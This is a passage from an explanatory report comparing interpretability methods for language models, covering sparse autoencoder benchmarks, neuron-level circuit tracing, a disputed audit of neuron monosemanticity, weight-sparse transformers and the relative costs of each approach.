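| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen with labelled data | 0.917 | 0.157 |
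| Word counts, without the model's activations | 0.914 | not applicable |

Most of the failure in detection comes from the latents' descriptions. Choosing the latent with labelled data instead of by its description closed 90% of the gap to the difference in means. The autoencoders usually had a suitable latent, but the published description that matched the concept was attached to a different one. Word counts also scored well, which suggests that many of these concepts are tied to particular words and are therefore easy to detect by any reasonable method.

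The choice of latent made no difference to steering, and both versions performed far worse than prompting. The linear probe detected concepts very well but steered worse than the latents did, so a direction that is good for detection isn't necessarily good for steering.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that AxBench underrated autoencoders. They searched for latents using posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts by topic. For every latent and tag, they measured how well they could predict a post's tag from the share of its tokens on which the latent fires. They dropped rare tags, as well as latents with little influence on the model's output, and kept the 50 best pairs. They then chose a steering strength for each pair separately.

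At several sites, the selected latents steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but less well than prompting. Removing the filter for influence on the output lowered the scores only modestly. A latent that reliably fires on a topic therefore often makes the model write about it too, which is good causal evidence that the latent's label is right. Very sparse autoencoders, with an L0 of about 10, steered about as well as less sparse ones.

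The comparison with LoRA makes the latents look better than it should, though. Keeping the 50 best pairs shows that some latents steer well, but a user who needs a particular concept may not find it among them. LoRA was also scored on AxBench's original concepts, while the latents were scored on Stack Exchange tags, which are simpler. Prompting, too, scored higher with the tags than with the original concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with latents as a form of controlled damage to the model, more useful for research than for products.

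### Concepts nobody thought to label

All these tests begin with a concept that someone has already named. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that the negative results apply only to such tasks, and that autoencoders are powerful tools for finding concepts nobody had in mind. For example, a medical researcher could look for latents that predict a health outcome and then examine what they respond to. A probe can't be used this way because it needs labels for the concept from the start.

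Some of the evidence for this reply comes from the negative studies themselves. When Smith and colleagues looked for the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests, one of the top latents seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a classifier could have scored well by treating every question as harmless. The team removed such differences in format before the main experiment, so the autoencoder contributed to the linear probe's near-perfect result.

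Kantamneni and colleagues made two similar findings. A latent that fires mainly on punctuation separated ChatGPT's texts from human ones with a score of 0.82, because ChatGPT's texts in that dataset more often ended in a full stop. Another latent responded to ungrammatical sentences but often didn't match the labels in CoLA, a standard collection of sentences marked as grammatical or not. Many of the labels were wrong. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, the majority vote differed from the label for 25% of them.

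Ordinary classifiers led to the same discoveries once the team tried them. The team ran the classifier for ChatGPT's texts over 2.8 million tokens of general text, looked at where its output was strongest, and again found punctuation. But an ordinary classifier gives only one direction per dataset, while an autoencoder can give several separate clues. The grammar latent also did much better than the classifiers on the mislabelled sentences, presumably because the classifiers were trained on the wrong labels.

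Marks sees another use for autoencoders in removing a concept that nobody has labelled separately. With the profession classifier from the SCR test, for example, a person could read the latents and switch off those about gender without collecting any data on gender. But deleting gendered words from the texts also worked well in the best-known test of this idea. He adds that searching the data by meaning was a good substitute for autoencoders in a model-auditing exercise. Another participant in the discussion asked whether autoencoders generate better hypotheses than methods that don't need a lot of computing up front.

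The argument for using sparse autoencoders for discovery is sound, since methods that need labels can't find a concept nobody has labelled. But these examples are anecdotes, and a method that needs less computing usually did as well later, which is easier once someone knows what to look for.

### Tracing circuits through neurons

Autoencoders became popular because neurons looked unreadable. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that some influential comparisons between the two used the wrong values for neurons. A layer's neurons are in its MLP, which computes each neuron's activation and then multiplies the activations by a matrix to produce its output. Earlier studies of circuits treated each entry of that output as a neuron, although each entry is a weighted sum of thousands of neuron activations.

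The difference matters because the MLP applies a non-linear function to each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with individual neurons during training. It does not apply such a function to the entries of its output or to those of the residual stream. Fereidouni and colleagues compared latents with entries of the residual stream.

A circuit is a small set of units that accounts for one of the model's behaviours. Arora and colleagues traced circuits for matching verbs to subjects in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The secretaries near the cars" it should prefer "have" to "has". Let m be the difference between the model's scores for the right and the wrong verb. To test a circuit, the team set every unit outside it to that unit's average value and measured m again:

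faithfulness = (m with only the circuit intact − m with no unit intact) / (m in the full model − m with no unit intact)

Completeness uses the same formula, but with only the units outside the circuit intact. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Suppose m is 4 in the full model and 0 with every unit set to its average. If m is 3.6 with only the circuit intact and 0.2 with only the other units intact, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.9 and its completeness is 0.05.

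To find the circuit, the team estimated how much each unit contributes to m and kept the units with the largest contributions. The usual method, integrated gradients, repeats the calculation at several points between two inputs, which took 10 backward passes through the model. A newer method, RelP, replaces the non-linear steps with fixed multiplications that give the same result for that input, and needs one backward pass.

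With the usual method, circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP output entries, but somewhat larger than circuits made of Llama Scope latents. Using RelP instead removed the remaining gap. With RelP, about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Tests on Gemma 2 models with Gemma Scope gave similar results. Neither Llama Scope nor Gemma Scope uses a design meant to prevent absorption, so a better autoencoder might regain some of the latents' advantage in circuit size.

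This experiment doesn't show that neurons are monosemantic, because a behaviour can depend on few neurons even if each has several meanings. A second experiment gives more evidence about meaning. The team asked the chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found 257 neurons that contributed strongly to the answer. It picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including groups for Dallas, for Texas and for saying "Austin". When the team suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states instead. In most of 50 such questions, changing the strength of a single neuron could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

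These are clear causal effects, but the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand because they were easy to interpret, so these neurons may not be typical of the other 234. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to read easily.

The method doesn't require training an autoencoder or keeping one in memory, but it does need descriptions of the neurons. These came from *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, in which Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) used a model of only 8 billion parameters to describe every neuron in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. They report that the descriptions score about as high on automated measures as a human expert's.

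### An audit of neurons

On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Its main evidence on language models is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main function, about 7% have two related ones, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained.

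A neuron in a recent language model can take negative as well as positive values, and a pole seems to be one of these two sides. Counting poles gives a more favourable figure than counting neurons would, because a neuron that responds to one thing when positive and to something unrelated when negative has two meanings but counts as two poles with one meaning each. Even if a neuron only had to have one meaning per pole, only about 81% of neurons would pass, assuming the two sides are independent.

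Cammarata also returns to the cat-and-car neuron from *Zoom In*, which he now thinks detects a pointed, V-shaped outline. The neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it fires for pool tables too, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The examples that don't make it fire are more convincing, because it is easy to find something in common among any set of things a neuron responds to.

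He calls this recursive generalization. During training, a neuron first responds to one pattern and then to related patterns, which may lead to further related ones. One language neuron responds to the letters "iy", then to "diy", then to "do it yourself". This would explain how such different inputs came to share a neuron without superposition packing them together arbitrarily. But someone who sees the neuron fire still can't tell whether the text contains a pair of letters or a phrase about home repairs. The neuron would therefore not be monosemantic in the stricter sense of firing for only one concept.

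Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, made much the same objection. He called the work interesting but said the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. According to the Hindustan Times article, he also worries that knowing a neuron's main function gives an incomplete understanding. For example, a neuron for pointed objects could have quite a different function when it fires together with other neurons.

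The audit's most quoted comparison is with a 2023 project at OpenAI, in which Cammarata's team could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning, with a sampling error of about four percentage points either way. But the two figures measure different things. The 1.7% depended on what the automated tools of 2023 could describe, while the 70% depends on a judgement about whether a neuron has one main job. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the debate in *I Can See Everything* (2026) and thinks the work is important, also warns that the two figures are not directly comparable.

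Other methods count many more meanings. *NeuronScope* (2026) breaks a neuron's behaviour into conditions and groups similar ones. In one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, it found about five groups per neuron on average. The number depends on how finely the method sorts the conditions, just as Cammarata's figure depends on how many offshoots he allows within one job. For example, "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself" could count as one meaning or three.

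A blind comparison of neurons and latents from the same large model, judged by the same people, would help most. Bricken and colleagues' blind comparison in 2023 clearly favoured latents, but it covered only a small one-layer model, and larger models may well have clearer neurons. Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis, and the technical paper had not yet been published when it appeared.

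Even if he is right, neurons would replace only some autoencoders, because the residual stream and the outputs of attention, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens, have no neurons. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, expects that no single tool will prove best, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. He thinks MLPs are already fairly sparse and tractable, but expects the residual stream and attention to need other methods.

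### Training the model to be sparse

Neurons would be easier to understand if each had only a few connections. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes language models trained under this restriction. After each training step, the team kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A neuron with few inputs and outputs has less opportunity to mix unrelated concepts, and a person can follow its connections one at a time.

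The team then chose small tasks in Python code, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and removed as many of the model's units as possible while it could still do the task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Their units often matched simple concepts, such as whether a quotation mark is single or double.

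A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing, in training and in use, as an ordinary model of the same ability, partly because GPUs handle scattered weights inefficiently. If the ratio held for larger models, a sparse model as able as Gemma 2 9B would need over 600 times as much computing as the whole Gemma Scope suite. The team had trouble keeping its models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. A sparse model is also a separate model, so studying it doesn't directly explain one that people already use, although the team has early results on linking sparse models to ordinary ones.

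Ordinary models may be moving slightly in this direction anyway. Arora and colleagues note that many newer models use only a few of their MLPs on each token, and suspect that changes to MLP design have also made neurons sparser.

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders (2026) do not use units with a single meaning. One language model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. The description can combine as many concepts as necessary, so nobody has to label latents, but reading an activation requires generating text.

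### Prices compared

The computing requirements of these methods are hard to compare because some apply to each concept and others to a whole model. The autoencoder in the table is the one from the earlier worked example on Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents.

| Route | Cost | What it delivers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples with a probe or difference in means | Under 1 cent of data per concept | The best detection | Someone has to name the concept first |
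| Sparse autoencoder | About 12 GPU-hours, plus about $94 for a language model to read example texts | Tens of thousands of candidate concepts | Missing, absorbed and unstable latents |
| The model's own neurons | No training, only descriptions | Units the model really computes with | MLPs only, and their singleness is in dispute |
| Weight-sparse model | 100 to 1,000 times the compute of an ordinary model | Very small circuits | Small models, built specially |

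In AxBench, a labelled example cost less than $0.00006, and each concept needed 144 of them. At an illustrative price of $2 per GPU-hour, training and labelling the autoencoder costs about $118, which would buy labelled data for almost 14,000 concepts. Someone with a list of 100 concepts can buy labelled data for all of them for under a dollar, and so has little reason to train an autoencoder.

Someone without a list can't spend the money that way, but may not need to spend $118 either. Smith and colleagues suggest looking for much cheaper autoencoders of acceptable quality, now that few people expect a perfect list of a model's concepts. Ghosh and colleagues' results suggest that using a tenth of the usual data may be one way to get them. The cost of labelling can fall even further. To find out how two datasets differ, a researcher only has to describe the latents that differ most between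 them, and reading the example texts for 100 latents costs about 13 cents.
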